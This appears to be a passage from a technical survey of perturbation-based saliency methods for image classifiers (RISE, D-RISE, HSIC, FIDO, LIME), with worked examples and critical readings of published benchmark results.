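S(u) ≈ [1 / (p·N)] · Σ f(x·M_i) · M_i(u)

Each mask adds its score to the pixels it keeps. Plain occlusion measures importance as a difference between two outputs, but S(u) is an average of scores, so an irrelevant pixel gets the average score of the masked images instead of zero. Only the differences between pixels are informative, and evidence against the class appears as below-average values, not negative ones.

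Every forward pass returns the probabilities of all classes, so one set of masked images gives a heatmap for each class. For a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 predicted both "sheep" and "cow". The heatmaps linked "sheep" to the white animals and "cow" to a black one, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Making the masks

For a 224×224 image, each mask takes three steps:

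1. Fill a 7×7 grid with zeros and ones, each with a probability of 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values according to distance.
3. Cut out a 224×224 piece, shifted by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction.

Petsiuk and colleagues start from a small grid for two reasons. Masks that switch single pixels on and off could change the output the way adversarial examples do. There would also be 2^50,176 such masks, and averaging over a larger set takes more samples. The grid allows 2^49 masks, or about 563 trillion, which is still too many to run, but each sample tests 49 cells instead of 50,176 pixels.

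Interpolation keeps sharp edges out of the masked images and makes the heatmap smooth. Petsiuk and colleagues say only that the shift makes the masking more flexible. Without it, the cell boundaries would fall in the same places in every mask, and the heatmap would be an enlargement of 49 numbers.

The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, so the derivation no longer holds exactly. A half-visible pixel receives half of the mask's score in the estimate.

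RISE uses the same kind of grey fill as a sliding patch but covers much more of the image. About 95% of the masks keep between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells, so RISE nearly always tests a region while about half of the rest of the image is hidden.

### The two wheels under random masks

When either wheel of the car is enough for the classifier, a sliding patch gives both wheels zero. Random masks change this. Divide the photograph into four cells, and let the probability of "car" be 0.8 if at least one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise. Six random masks might give these results, where 1 marks a kept cell:

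| Mask | Front wheel | Rear wheel | Road | Sky | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of scores where kept | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | |
| Estimate from six masks | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | |
| Average over all 16 masks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |

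The estimate divides each sum by p·N = 3. Over all 16 possible masks, both wheels score higher than the road and the sky. Half of the masks hide the front wheel, and in those the outcome depends on the rear wheel, so the scores reflect its importance.

With only six masks, the rear wheel gets the same score as the road and the sky. Only two masks happened to keep it, but the formula divides by the expected number, three. Dividing by the number of masks that actually kept each region would give the rear wheel its correct 0.80, the road 0.53 and the sky 0.40.

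Random masks recover only part of what the single patch misses. If the classifier needs both wheels, the full average gives each wheel 0.4 and the background 0.2. The gap is 0.2 again, so the two heatmaps look identical once the software stretches them over the same colour range. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) criticises perturbation methods in general for usually reducing their results to a single score per region.

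For p = 0.5, a cell's value minus the average over all masks is half the average effect of removing that cell, taken over every combination of the other cells. This resembles the Shapley value, but the Shapley value gives equal total weight to each possible number of visible cells, while RISE gives almost all the weight to half-covered images.

### Comparison with the sliding patch

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, numbers they chose by experiment. On the ImageNet validation images, they report these deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better):

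| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE scores best in every column, and the sliding patch scores worst. On VGG16, RISE's lead over LIME in deletion is only 0.0034, while its score varied with a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also ran ResNet-50 about 18 times as often as the sliding 64-pixel patch, which has about 441 positions.

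A later experiment makes it possible to separate the masks from the budget. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took the RISE procedure apart and tested over 300 combinations of its components on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Their score is the area under the probability curve when the least important pixels go first, minus the area when the most important go first, so higher is better. They divided each image into about 49 segments and filled the removed ones with the average colour. Averaged over the other settings, the RISE formula gave these scores:

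| Segments removed | Masked images | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 |
| Random half | 50 | 16.0 |
| Random half | 400 | 22.9 |
| Random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 |

With the same amount of compute, removing random combinations of segments scored 2.7 points higher than removing single segments. Using more combinations added another 9.6 points, mostly from the first 400 masks. Removing single segments from a fixed division can't be extended this way because it runs out of segments. The formula that turns the outputs into a heatmap made little difference, as the four formulas scored between 24.0 and 25.8 with the largest number of random masks. Using the soft masks to spread the values over pixels gave clearly better results on average than assigning one value to each segment.

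Their pointing results for RISE are within 3 percentage points of those that Fong and colleagues later reported. With ResNet-50, RISE scored 88.9% on PASCAL VOC and 55.6% on COCO. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, scored slightly higher, at 90.6% and 58.4%, but it works only on certain network designs.

Independent tests show more mixed results. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods on 100 images from each of three datasets. On ImageNet with VGG16, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.40 for the next method. It came fifth on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.044. The best two methods, which trace the output back through the network's layers, scored 0.014. On CIFAR-10, RISE led on both measures. It took about 21 seconds to produce a map for one ImageNet photograph, compared with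 a quarter of a second for Grad-CAM.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, also found RISE strong on insertion, where it beat every other method on all four of their networks. They think part of this lead comes from RISE's spread-out maps, because insertion starts from a nearly empty image and gives higher scores to maps that soon add secondary evidence too. Sharp maps tend to score better on deletion.

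### Noise, blur and small objects

Some of the maps that Petsiuk and colleagues show still have background noise, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. The small deviations in their table don't reflect this noise, because those deviations are for averages over the whole dataset.

If the masked images have an average probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then, ignoring the soft edges, the estimated importance of an irrelevant cell has a standard deviation between runs of about 0.029 with 400 masks and about 0.009 with 4,000. Halving this noise takes four times as many masks. Dividing by the actual number of masks that kept the cell, as in the wheel example, would halve it here without adding masks.

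The heatmap stays blurred even with unlimited masks. If the output depends only on one pixel, in proportion to its mask value, the heatmap shows a smooth blob around that pixel. Along a row, the blob falls to a quarter of its height 32 pixels away and reaches zero at 64 pixels. A bird 10 pixels wide therefore looks much the same in the heatmap as one 30 pixels wide.

A finer grid would reduce the blur but increase the noise, because each cell would have a smaller effect among many more random changes. A coarse grid has the opposite problem and may hide a small object along with its surroundings. As with the sliding patch, no single size suits all objects. Petsiuk and colleagues saw the noise especially in images with objects of different sizes.

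Averaging removes some effects of the grey fill but not others. If grey lowers the probability equally wherever it falls, every pixel's score drops by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the effect depends on where the grey falls, as when a grey square over a French horn produced the label "notebook", it affects the heatmap no matter how many masks the researcher uses.

### D-RISE for object detectors

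RISE needs one number from each run of the model. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word. An object detector is harder to explain because it returns many boxes for each image, each with its own position and class probabilities.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted the method under the name D-RISE. They choose a target box with a label, run the detector on each masked image, and compare every box it returns with the target:

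similarity = (intersection over union) · (cosine similarity of the class probabilities) · (objectness)

D-RISE computes a box's similarity by multiplying its overlap, class similarity and objectness. Objectness is the detector's probability that the box contains any object, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't report it. The highest similarity among the boxes becomes the mask's weight. If that box has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the weight is 0.36. Because the factors are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong label gets a low similarity.

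The target can also be an object that the detector missed. For an undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector responded to them but lost the object at a later stage. For sinks, the average map showed high importance above the box, where the tap usually is.

The most convincing test of D-RISE used a planted error. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues put a coloured dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in the training images and trained a YOLOv3 detector on them. When they moved the dot elsewhere in a test image, the detector detected a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. They knew the cause of the error in advance, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. However, they show only individual examples and give no success rate.

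On COCO, the highest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the detected object's box 96.6% of the time, against 73.0% for plain gradients and 52.3% for Grad-CAM. The two older methods were at a disadvantage because they explained only the class probability, not the box's position. D-RISE's deletion score was only slightly better than that of gradients (0.0440 against 0.0464, where lower is better).

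D-RISE normally uses 5,000 masks from a 16×16 grid. Explaining all the detections in an image then takes about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. With the same number of masks from a 30×30 grid, the maps had more speckles, as expected from the trade-off between blur and noise.

### Fewer runs and other masks

Running the classifier takes up nearly all the computing time, so several later methods are designed to get more information from each run. Novello and colleagues keep the random 7×7 grid, but with hard edges and a black fill, and replace the average with HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. HSIC is zero only if the output has the same distribution whether or not the mask keeps the cell, so it can also detect a change in spread that leaves the average unchanged. With 1,536 masks on ResNet-50, their method scored 0.105 in deletion against 0.114 for RISE, and 0.481 in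 insertion against 0.554. It took 1.7 seconds, compared with 8.4 for RISE.

However, HSIC values have no sign, so in the photograph of the dog and the cat, the cat would count as important with no indication that it is evidence against "dog". An extension of the method measures pairs of cells. In a picture of a puma, the two sides of the whiskers mattered more together (9.2) than any single cell did (8.2), though Novello and colleagues selected that picture because it shows the effect well.

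They also compared each method's maps with the map that the same method produced from 13,000 masks, and HSIC converged much faster than RISE. This comparison measures how quickly a map stabilises but doesn't test whether the map is correct.

*Less is More* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for sound recordings, which the models receive as spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies over time. With 500 runs each on the ImageBind model, RISE scored better than HSIC in both deletion (0.078 to 0.089) and insertion (0.195 to 0.142), and it also scored better on a second model. HSIC's advantage at small budgets therefore doesn't hold for every model and kind of data. The paper's own method, LIMA, searches for a small set of decisive regions. It needs 1,660 runs by default, so it takes more computation than RISE with 500 masks.

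*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method that varies each region's mask value continuously between 0 and 1 and calculates Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each region. The finer masks are meant to explore the classifier's response in more detail, but in tests on ResNet-50 by Novello and colleagues, the method scored much worse than RISE on insertion (0.370 against 0.554) and slightly worse on deletion.

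*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* points to Transformer Input Sampling, a version of RISE for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and convert each into a list of numbers called a token. The method samples tokens instead of pixels. If the network never receives the unsampled tokens, it has no grey fill to react to. The same review suggests stratified sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly over the possibilities, to reduce the number of runs.

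*PhaseWin* (2026), which searches for the best order in which to reveal 50 superpixels, reports the number of model runs alongside each method's accuracy. The 2018 comparison would have been easier to judge if it had also included the number of runs.

Researchers still use plain RISE to check other methods. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, describe an analyst who explains a humidity forecast with Integrated Gradients and then runs RISE, which highlights similar regions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid, on the reasoning that if a method built for a particular network design beats RISE, its advantage comes from fitting that design. But RISE could also lose because of its own blur and sampling noise, so a fair control would repeat the comparison with more masks and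 a different grid.

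## Filling dropped pixels with a generative network: FIDO

Learned blur masks and RISE both depend on how the classifier responds to blurred or grey holes, which are rare in its training data. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019) therefore asked instead which region would most change the decision if plausible alternatives replaced it. Their method, FIDO ("Fill-In the Drop Out region"), uses a generative network to generate the alternatives.

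Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea in their slides with a medical example. Someone who thinks part of an image shows cancer might explain that they wouldn't be worried if that area were its usual colour. They are comparing the suspicious patch with healthy tissue rather than with a grey square.

### The loss

Let R be the removed region and G a generative model. The classifier's output without R is an average over possible fills:

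p(c | x without R) = E[p(c | x with r in place of R)], where r comes from G(r | pixels outside R)

Prediction difference analysis estimates the same average for one square patch at a time, using a Gaussian model of the patch and a narrow border around it. In FIDO, R can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces, and G can use all the remaining pixels. FIDO searches for a good region by gradient descent, as Fong and Vedaldi did.

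The search measures the classifier's confidence in log odds:

s(x') = ln p(x') − ln(1 − p(x'))

The two objectives, averaged over random masks and fills, are

deletion: minimise E[s(x') + λ·Σ (1 − m(u))]

preservation: minimise E[−s(x') + λ·Σ m(u)]

(The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round, which would reward removing the whole image in the first case and keeping all of it in the second.)

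Chang and colleagues usually set λ to 0.001. Under the preservation objective, keeping 1,000 more pixels, about 2% of the image, is then worthwhile only if it raises the log odds by more than 1, for example by raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Log odds have no upper limit, so keeping more pixels can improve the objective even when the classifier is already confident. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, enough to justify 2,300 extra pixels. The highlighted area therefore depends on λ, a problem that Fong and colleagues tried to solve in 2019 by fixing the area.

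The loss also averages log odds, while the formula for the missing region averages probabilities. Suppose one fill gives a probability of 0.999 and another gives 0.5. The average probability is 0.75, but the average log odds correspond to a probability of 0.97. A few fills with probabilities very close to 0 or 1 can thus outweigh others with probabilities near 0.5.

### Learning a probability for every pixel

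FIDO does not learn the mask itself. It learns θ, the probability of keeping each pixel, in a loop:

1. Start with θ = 0.5 everywhere, on a 56×56 grid enlarged to the size of the image.
2. Draw a batch of binary masks, keeping each pixel with its own probability.
3. Fill the removed pixels in each masked image with the inpainter.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and calculate the loss.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

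The heatmap is the value of θ after 300 batches. Chang and colleagues report that computing it takes about one minute per image on one graphics processor. They got unsatisfactory results with fewer than four masks per batch, probably because the gradients were too noisy, so a heatmap requires at least 1,200 filled images.

The random draw in step 2 is an obstacle to gradient descent. Raising θ from 0.70 to 0.71 usually leaves the drawn mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero. FIDO therefore uses the Concrete distribution, a continuous approximation of a coin toss. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, give the formula with a misplaced bracket. The correct version is

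m = sigmoid([ln θ − ln(1 − θ) + ln v − ln(1 − v)] / t)

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a setting called the temperature, and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.7 and Chang and colleagues' temperature of 0.1, v = 0.5 gives m = 0.9998 and v = 0.2 gives m = 0.005. The result is above 0.5 whenever v is above 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. The mask values are nearly binary, but they change smoothly with θ, so the search can follow a gradient. With a temperature of 1, the same two draws give 0.70 and 0.37, which don't clearly keep or remove the pixel. The approximation slightly biases the gradients.

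It is tempting to read θ = 0.5 as "half as important as θ = 1", but the loss doesn't support this. If θ changes for one pixel while the others stay fixed, the expected loss is

θ·(loss with the pixel kept) + (1 − θ)·(loss with the pixel removed)

This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at θ = 0 or θ = 1 unless the two losses are equal. Intermediate values must come from equal losses, from the enlarged grid and the smoothness penalty, or from a search that stopped too early.

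Because FIDO draws each pixel independently, it also can't represent "keep one dog or the other" in the photograph of two similar dogs. The preservation search has to settle on one dog, and the heatmap doesn't show that the other would have worked as well. Chang and colleagues show one example in which four random seeds gave similar maps, but this doesn't test redundant evidence. They say in their slides that a method should probably offer more than one explanation.

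### Holes need edges

A blur mask can take any value between 0 and 1, because m = 0.5 means a weaker blur, but an inpainter needs a binary mask to separate the missing pixels from the ones it can use as context. Agarwal and Nguyen describe the network in FIDO as taking a colour image and a binary mask.

A pixel with m = 0.5 is neither present nor missing, so it is unclear how the inpainter should treat it. Suppose the mask is halfway through removing a cat's whiskers. If the inpainter treats those pixels as present, the whiskers can influence what it paints nearby. If it treats them as missing, it paints something else there, but the masking formula blends this equally with the original, and the whiskers remain faintly visible. FIDO instead samples binary masks, in which every pixel is either context or part of a hole. At θ = 0.5, each whisker pixel is kept in about half of the samples and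 replaced in the rest. Since the draws are independent, a single sample keeps about half of the whisker pixels, scattered at random, and the whiskers disappear completely only as θ approaches 0.

According to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020), the public version of FIDO's main inpainter was trained only on rectangular holes. FIDO begins with thousands of scattered single-pixel holes and ends with irregular regions, so the inpainter must fill holes unlike those it was trained on. The filled images may still be more natural than grey ones, but they are not samples from the true distribution, as the formula assumes they are.

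### Six fills

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills. Three are older and don't depend on the shape of the hole: the average colour of the training images, a copy of the image blurred by 10 pixels, and random colours with Gaussian noise.

The other three use the pixels that remain. The local fill is the average of the kept pixels in a 15×15 window. Chang and colleagues group it with the generative methods, though it produces only smooth colour. The variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it with the hole filled. The sixth fill comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. Chang and colleagues used the existing Contextual Attention GAN, which can reuse texture from other parts of the image. FIDO with this fill is called FIDO-CA.

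Filling holes with the VAE's average prediction worked better than filling them with random samples. This choice is practical, but it departs from the original question because the classifier's output for one average fill can differ from its average output over many fills. For example, if a hole could contain either a dog or grass, the average fill is a blurry mixture that looks like neither.

To compare the fills, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled the holes and recorded ResNet's probability for the correct class. They reasoned that random removal should leave the object recognisable, so a good fill should keep the probability high. The VAE and the GAN consistently did better than the other fills. This is good evidence that simple fills disturb the classifier even when they remove little information. However, a fill would also score well by reconstructing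 the removed evidence, which does not always help to explain a classifier.

The generative fills reduced artifacts but did not eliminate them. With finer grids, even FIDO-CA highlighted small spots away from the object, so Chang and colleagues kept the 56×56 grid and a total variation penalty of 0.01. Stronger penalties removed more spots but risked removing real evidence.

### Why FIDO preserves the class

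FIDO can use either objective, but Chang and colleagues chose preservation for their main experiments. The deletion maps contained more artifacts, especially when the fill was the average colour. Chang and colleagues suspect that deletion is too easy. The search can lower the target's probability by raising that of any of ImageNet's other 999 classes, so it has many ways to exploit meaningless patterns. Preservation requires evidence for one specific class, which is harder to produce by accident.

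They also suggest that background texture, which a preservation mask usually removes, may be easier for the inpainter to generate than an object. Agarwal and Nguyen later argued the opposite, because this inpainter was not trained to paint a whole background around an isolated object.

Using an inpainter also changes what a preservation heatmap means. With a grey fill, the kept region must contain enough evidence by itself, but with an inpainter it only has to contain enough for the inpainter to rebuild the rest. If keeping a bird's head leads the network to paint feathers around it, those feathers help maintain the score, and the search can leave the real ones out. FIDO therefore finds a region that is sufficient for the inpainter and the classifier together. Deletion, which removes the evidence and checks whether the decision changes, is closer to the original question about plausible alternatives.

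### A goose and a fishing net

ResNet gave one photograph the label "goose" with a probability of 1.000. When FIDO-CA kept only parts of the head and body and the GAN filled in the rest, the probability was still 0.999. Chang and colleagues then removed more of the kept region by hand. The probability was 0.945 without the head and 0.347 without the body.

The head seems almost irrelevant here, since losing it lowers the probability by only 0.054. But in log odds, the measure that FIDO uses, losing the head causes a drop of about 4.1 and losing the body about 7.5, so both parts matter a great deal on this scale. The example also shows that the search did not simply keep a region that the GAN could replace without lowering the classifier's score.

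For comparison, they used the mask from Dabkowski and Gal's trained network, which covers the goose more coarsely. With a simple fill, the goose's probability was only 0.448. Both the mask and the fill changed, so this comparison does not show which caused the drop.

In another photograph, FIDO-CA highlighted part of the net around a tench, while Dabkowski and Gal's mask left the net out. Chang and colleagues suggest that the net is useful context for the classifier, which is plausible if many training photographs show caught fish. Testing the classifier on tench without nets, or on nets without tench, would have given much stronger evidence.

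The maps also differed between classifiers. For one bird that all three networks classified correctly, AlexNet's map concentrated on the body, while the VGG and ResNet maps concentrated more on the head.

Chang and colleagues measured artifacts as the share of the highlighted region that fell outside the labelled box on 1,971 images. FIDO-CA had the smallest share, which fits the claim that generative fills produce fewer stray marks. But the measure can't distinguish accidental spots from context that the classifier uses, so it counts any highlighted net outside the fish's box as an artifact.

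### Good crops and poor boxes

The largest test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a ResNet classifier. Lower values are better in both columns:

| Method | Localization error (%) | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.029 |
| Centred box, half the area | 46.9 | 0.414 |
| Gradient | 52.1 | 0.577 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9 | 0.433 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's network | 47.8 | 0.076 |
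| FIDO, average colour | 53.1 | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6 | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colours | 50.8 | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7 | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2 | 0.433 |
| FIDO, GAN | 57.0 | −0.021 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.0 | 0.392 |

The GAN has the best saliency metric score in the table but the worst localization error of the six fills. Its error is only 2.7 points lower than that of a box around the entire image.

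Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO-CA keeps only the pixels needed to maintain the classifier's confidence, while people draw boxes around whole objects. The definition of localization error supports this. If the box from the heatmap lies entirely inside the labelled box, their intersection over union is the smaller area divided by the larger. A box around a bird's head that covers 30% of the labelled area scores 0.3 and counts as an error, even though every pixel belongs to the bird. Few of the highlighted pixels fall outside the labelled boxes, which also suggests that many of FIDO-CA's boxes are too small rather than misplaced. The paper does not report the size of the boxes, which would have confirmed whether this is the case.

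The saliency metric fits FIDO's aim better because it rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises, but it also rewards cropping in general. The centred box halves the area, which lowers the metric by 0.69, while the classifier's log probability falls by only about 0.08. The box ignores both the image and the classifier, yet it beats Grad-CAM and all six FIDO fills except the GAN.

Part of the GAN's lead may come from having fewer stray pixels. The crop has to contain every highlighted pixel, so a 50×50-pixel region in one corner plus one spot in the opposite corner produces a crop of nearly the whole photograph. A heatmap that is almost entirely correct can therefore score poorly. So the metric gives good evidence that FIDO-CA's maps are compact, but weaker evidence that they identify the right pixels.

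The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. Chang and colleagues chose the thresholds for the gradient and Grad-CAM maps on separate images to minimize localization error, but used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for FIDO's maps. This tuning favours the older methods on localization and may hurt them on the saliency metric.

Localization errors from different papers are even harder to compare. Dabkowski and Gal reported 36.7% for their ResNet-50 masks, but Chang and colleagues measured 47.8% with the released model. Agarwal and Nguyen later measured 27.9% for FIDO-CA on a different set of images.

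### Testing a GAN with the same GAN

Chang and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance and counted how many they had to remove to lower the log odds by a given percentage. They ran this test on 1,533 correctly classified photographs and filled the removed pixels with their strongest generator, the Contextual Attention GAN, rather than the zeros or other simple values used in earlier tests. FIDO with the VAE or the GAN needed fewer pixels than both FIDO with simple fills and the 2017 method.

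FIDO-CA has an obvious advantage here because the same GAN helped to produce its maps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the local average and the VAE also beat the simple fills without using the GAN. That makes it unlikely that the benefit of context-dependent fills comes entirely from matching the test, but it does not show how much of FIDO-CA's own result comes from that match. Repeating the test with each of the six fills would have shown this.

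The percentages depend on the GAN too. For each image, 100% is the drop in log odds when the GAN has replaced every pixel. The GAN then has no original pixels to match, so this reference point may carry little information about the photograph.

Chang and colleagues used the same λ of 0.001 for the 2017 method to make the comparison fair. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the 2017 method needs a penalty about five times as high to give visually similar maps, so using the same λ probably did not make the comparison fair.

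### Separating the masks from the fill

FIDO replaces the 2017 method's single continuous mask with random binary masks, and its blur with a generator. An ablation study, which removes or swaps parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested whether either change alone would be enough.

To use the GAN with a continuous mask, Chang and colleagues converted the mask into a binary one by cutting it at a threshold, and tried eight thresholds from 0 to 1. These are the saliency metrics on 1,000 images, where lower is better:

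| Fill | Continuous mask (2017) | Random binary masks (FIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.097 | 0.763 |
| Random colours | 0.912 | 0.784 |
| GAN | 0.535 at the best threshold | −0.092 |

Random masks improve the result for every fill, and the GAN improves it for both kinds of mask. The GAN's gain over blur is larger with random masks (0.855) than with the continuous mask (0.562). The best threshold was chosen on the test images, which favors the older method, so FIDO-CA's lead is convincing on this metric.

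The results for the continuous mask with the GAN also depended heavily on the threshold. The saliency metric was 1.272 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.535 at 0.3 and 1.103 at 0.5. The localization error was 79.1% at the threshold with the best saliency metric, but 57.5% at 0.4. This is because a small change in threshold can give the inpainter a very different hole from the same mask. If much of a dog has mask values around 0.35, for example, that whole region is above a threshold of 0.3 but below a threshold of 0.4.

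The generator did less well on localization, where FIDO's error on these 1,000 images was 52.1% with the GAN and 48.7% with blur.

Phang and colleagues later tested generative fills and binary masks with networks that predict a mask in one pass, as Dabkowski and Gal's does, and found no major localization gain from either. With a fixed ResNet-50 classifier, adding the Contextual Attention GAN raised the localization error from 36.1% to 39.4% and worsened the saliency metric from 0.04 to 0.11. DFNet, an inpainter trained on irregular holes, had a similar localization error of 39.6% but improved the saliency metric to −0.03.

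A trained masking network is already less likely to produce artifacts than a search on one image, so these results don't directly contradict the ablation. They suggest that part of FIDO's gain comes from the generator restraining an unstable search. DFNet's better saliency metric is consistent with rectangular training holes being a handicap, though the two inpainters differ in other ways.

### When the inpainter is too weak or too good

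Chang and colleagues say that FIDO's performance is limited by how well the generator captures the distribution of missing pixels, and they expect it to improve with better generators. In their slides, they add that GANs were good at generating images but still hard to condition on part of an image, and that the method needed fast inpainting. They also call parts of images "a blunt tool for explanation" and suggest using higher-level properties instead.

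A weak generator leaves visible seams or strange textures, and the classifier may react to those. Popescu and colleagues note that a good generator can restore the evidence that was removed, so the heatmap marks too little. This is a known drawback of conditional sampling.

This follows from FIDO's gradients. If the fill is fixed, changing the mask at pixel u changes the image in proportion to x(u) − r(u), the difference between the original and the fill. When the inpainter reproduces the original exactly, this difference is zero, so keeping the pixel does not affect the classifier's score. Under the preservation objective, only the size penalty remains, and it lowers θ towards zero. This is the same situation as the two identical pixels, and better generators would make it more common.

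Popescu and colleagues tried to solve this with knockoffs, a tool from statistics for deciding which variables matter. A knockoff is a substitute that fits the distribution of the data but resembles the original value as little as possible. They made one knockoff image for each handwritten digit by hiding a pixel, passing the image through a VAE, keeping the new value and repeating this for the next pixel. FIDO then took its fills from this image. Many of the knockoffs looked like a typical example of the same digit or like a complementary one.

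The size of the VAE's code had a strong effect. With a code of 16 numbers, the VAE overfitted and struck a poor balance between differing from the original and staying realistic. With 5 numbers, the balance was better than for the two other fills tested, an ordinary VAE inpainter and the plain background colour. Handwritten digits are a far easier case than photographs, where a substitute taken from a separate image may not match the surrounding pixels.

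## Changing only the fill: grey, blur and inpainting compared

Chang and colleagues compared six fills, but only within FIDO. Agarwal and Nguyen took three methods that normally use grey or blur and ran each with its usual fill and again with DeepFill-v1, the inpainter in FIDO-CA. Only the fill differs within each pair, so any difference between the two heatmaps should come from the fill.

They ran the experiment on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, with a separate ResNet-50 classifier and copy of DeepFill for each. From each dataset they drew 2,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. They also tried DeepFill-v2, a newer version that fills holes of any shape, and the overall results did not change significantly.

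The three methods are a sliding patch of 29×29 pixels, LIME, and a simplified blur mask called MP2. The generative version of the sliding patch, SP-G, runs the inpainter at every patch position and fills the patch with the result.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the classifier near one image with a model simple enough to read:

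1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Grey out a random set of them and run the classifier on the result. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each masked image a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of visible superpixels, using at most K of them.

Let z be the list of superpixels, with 1 for visible and 0 for grey, and D the distance between the masked image and the original. The fit minimises

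Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where f is the classifier's output and g(z) is the sum of the weights of the visible superpixels. Finding the best K superpixels exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those K by ordinary least squares. The weights are the heatmap. For images they set K to 10.

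The weighting in step 3 affects how LIME handles redundant evidence. In the car photograph, suppose the probability is 0.8 when at least one wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, and the linear model includes a constant term. If all four combinations of wheels count equally, each wheel gets a weight of 0.4. A classifier that needs both wheels also gives 0.4 for each, so the two heatmaps are the same, as they were with RISE. If the intact image instead counts 1, each image with one grey wheel 0.5, and the image with two grey wheels 0.1, the weights become 0.16 per wheel for the first classifier and 0.64 for the second. Concentrating on nearby images separates the two cases, but it also brings LIME closer to the sliding patch, which scores redundant wheels at zero.

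Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers they had trained to use at most 10 words for any book or DVD review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. Removing one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because a single removal often didn't change the prediction. These classifiers only use which words occur, so a review with a few words missing is still an ordinary input. The result may not carry over to photographs, which are no longer ordinary inputs once superpixels are greyed out.

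The LIME paper describes a test with a deliberately flawed image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood on snow. Of 27 people who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they also saw the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the same people answered both times, being asked again may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

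*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) considers how the choice of superpixels can change the explanation, and notes that LIME uses the Quick-Shift algorithm by default. A more basic limit, noted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that a linear model may describe the network badly. Some behaviour also cannot be explained with any set of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

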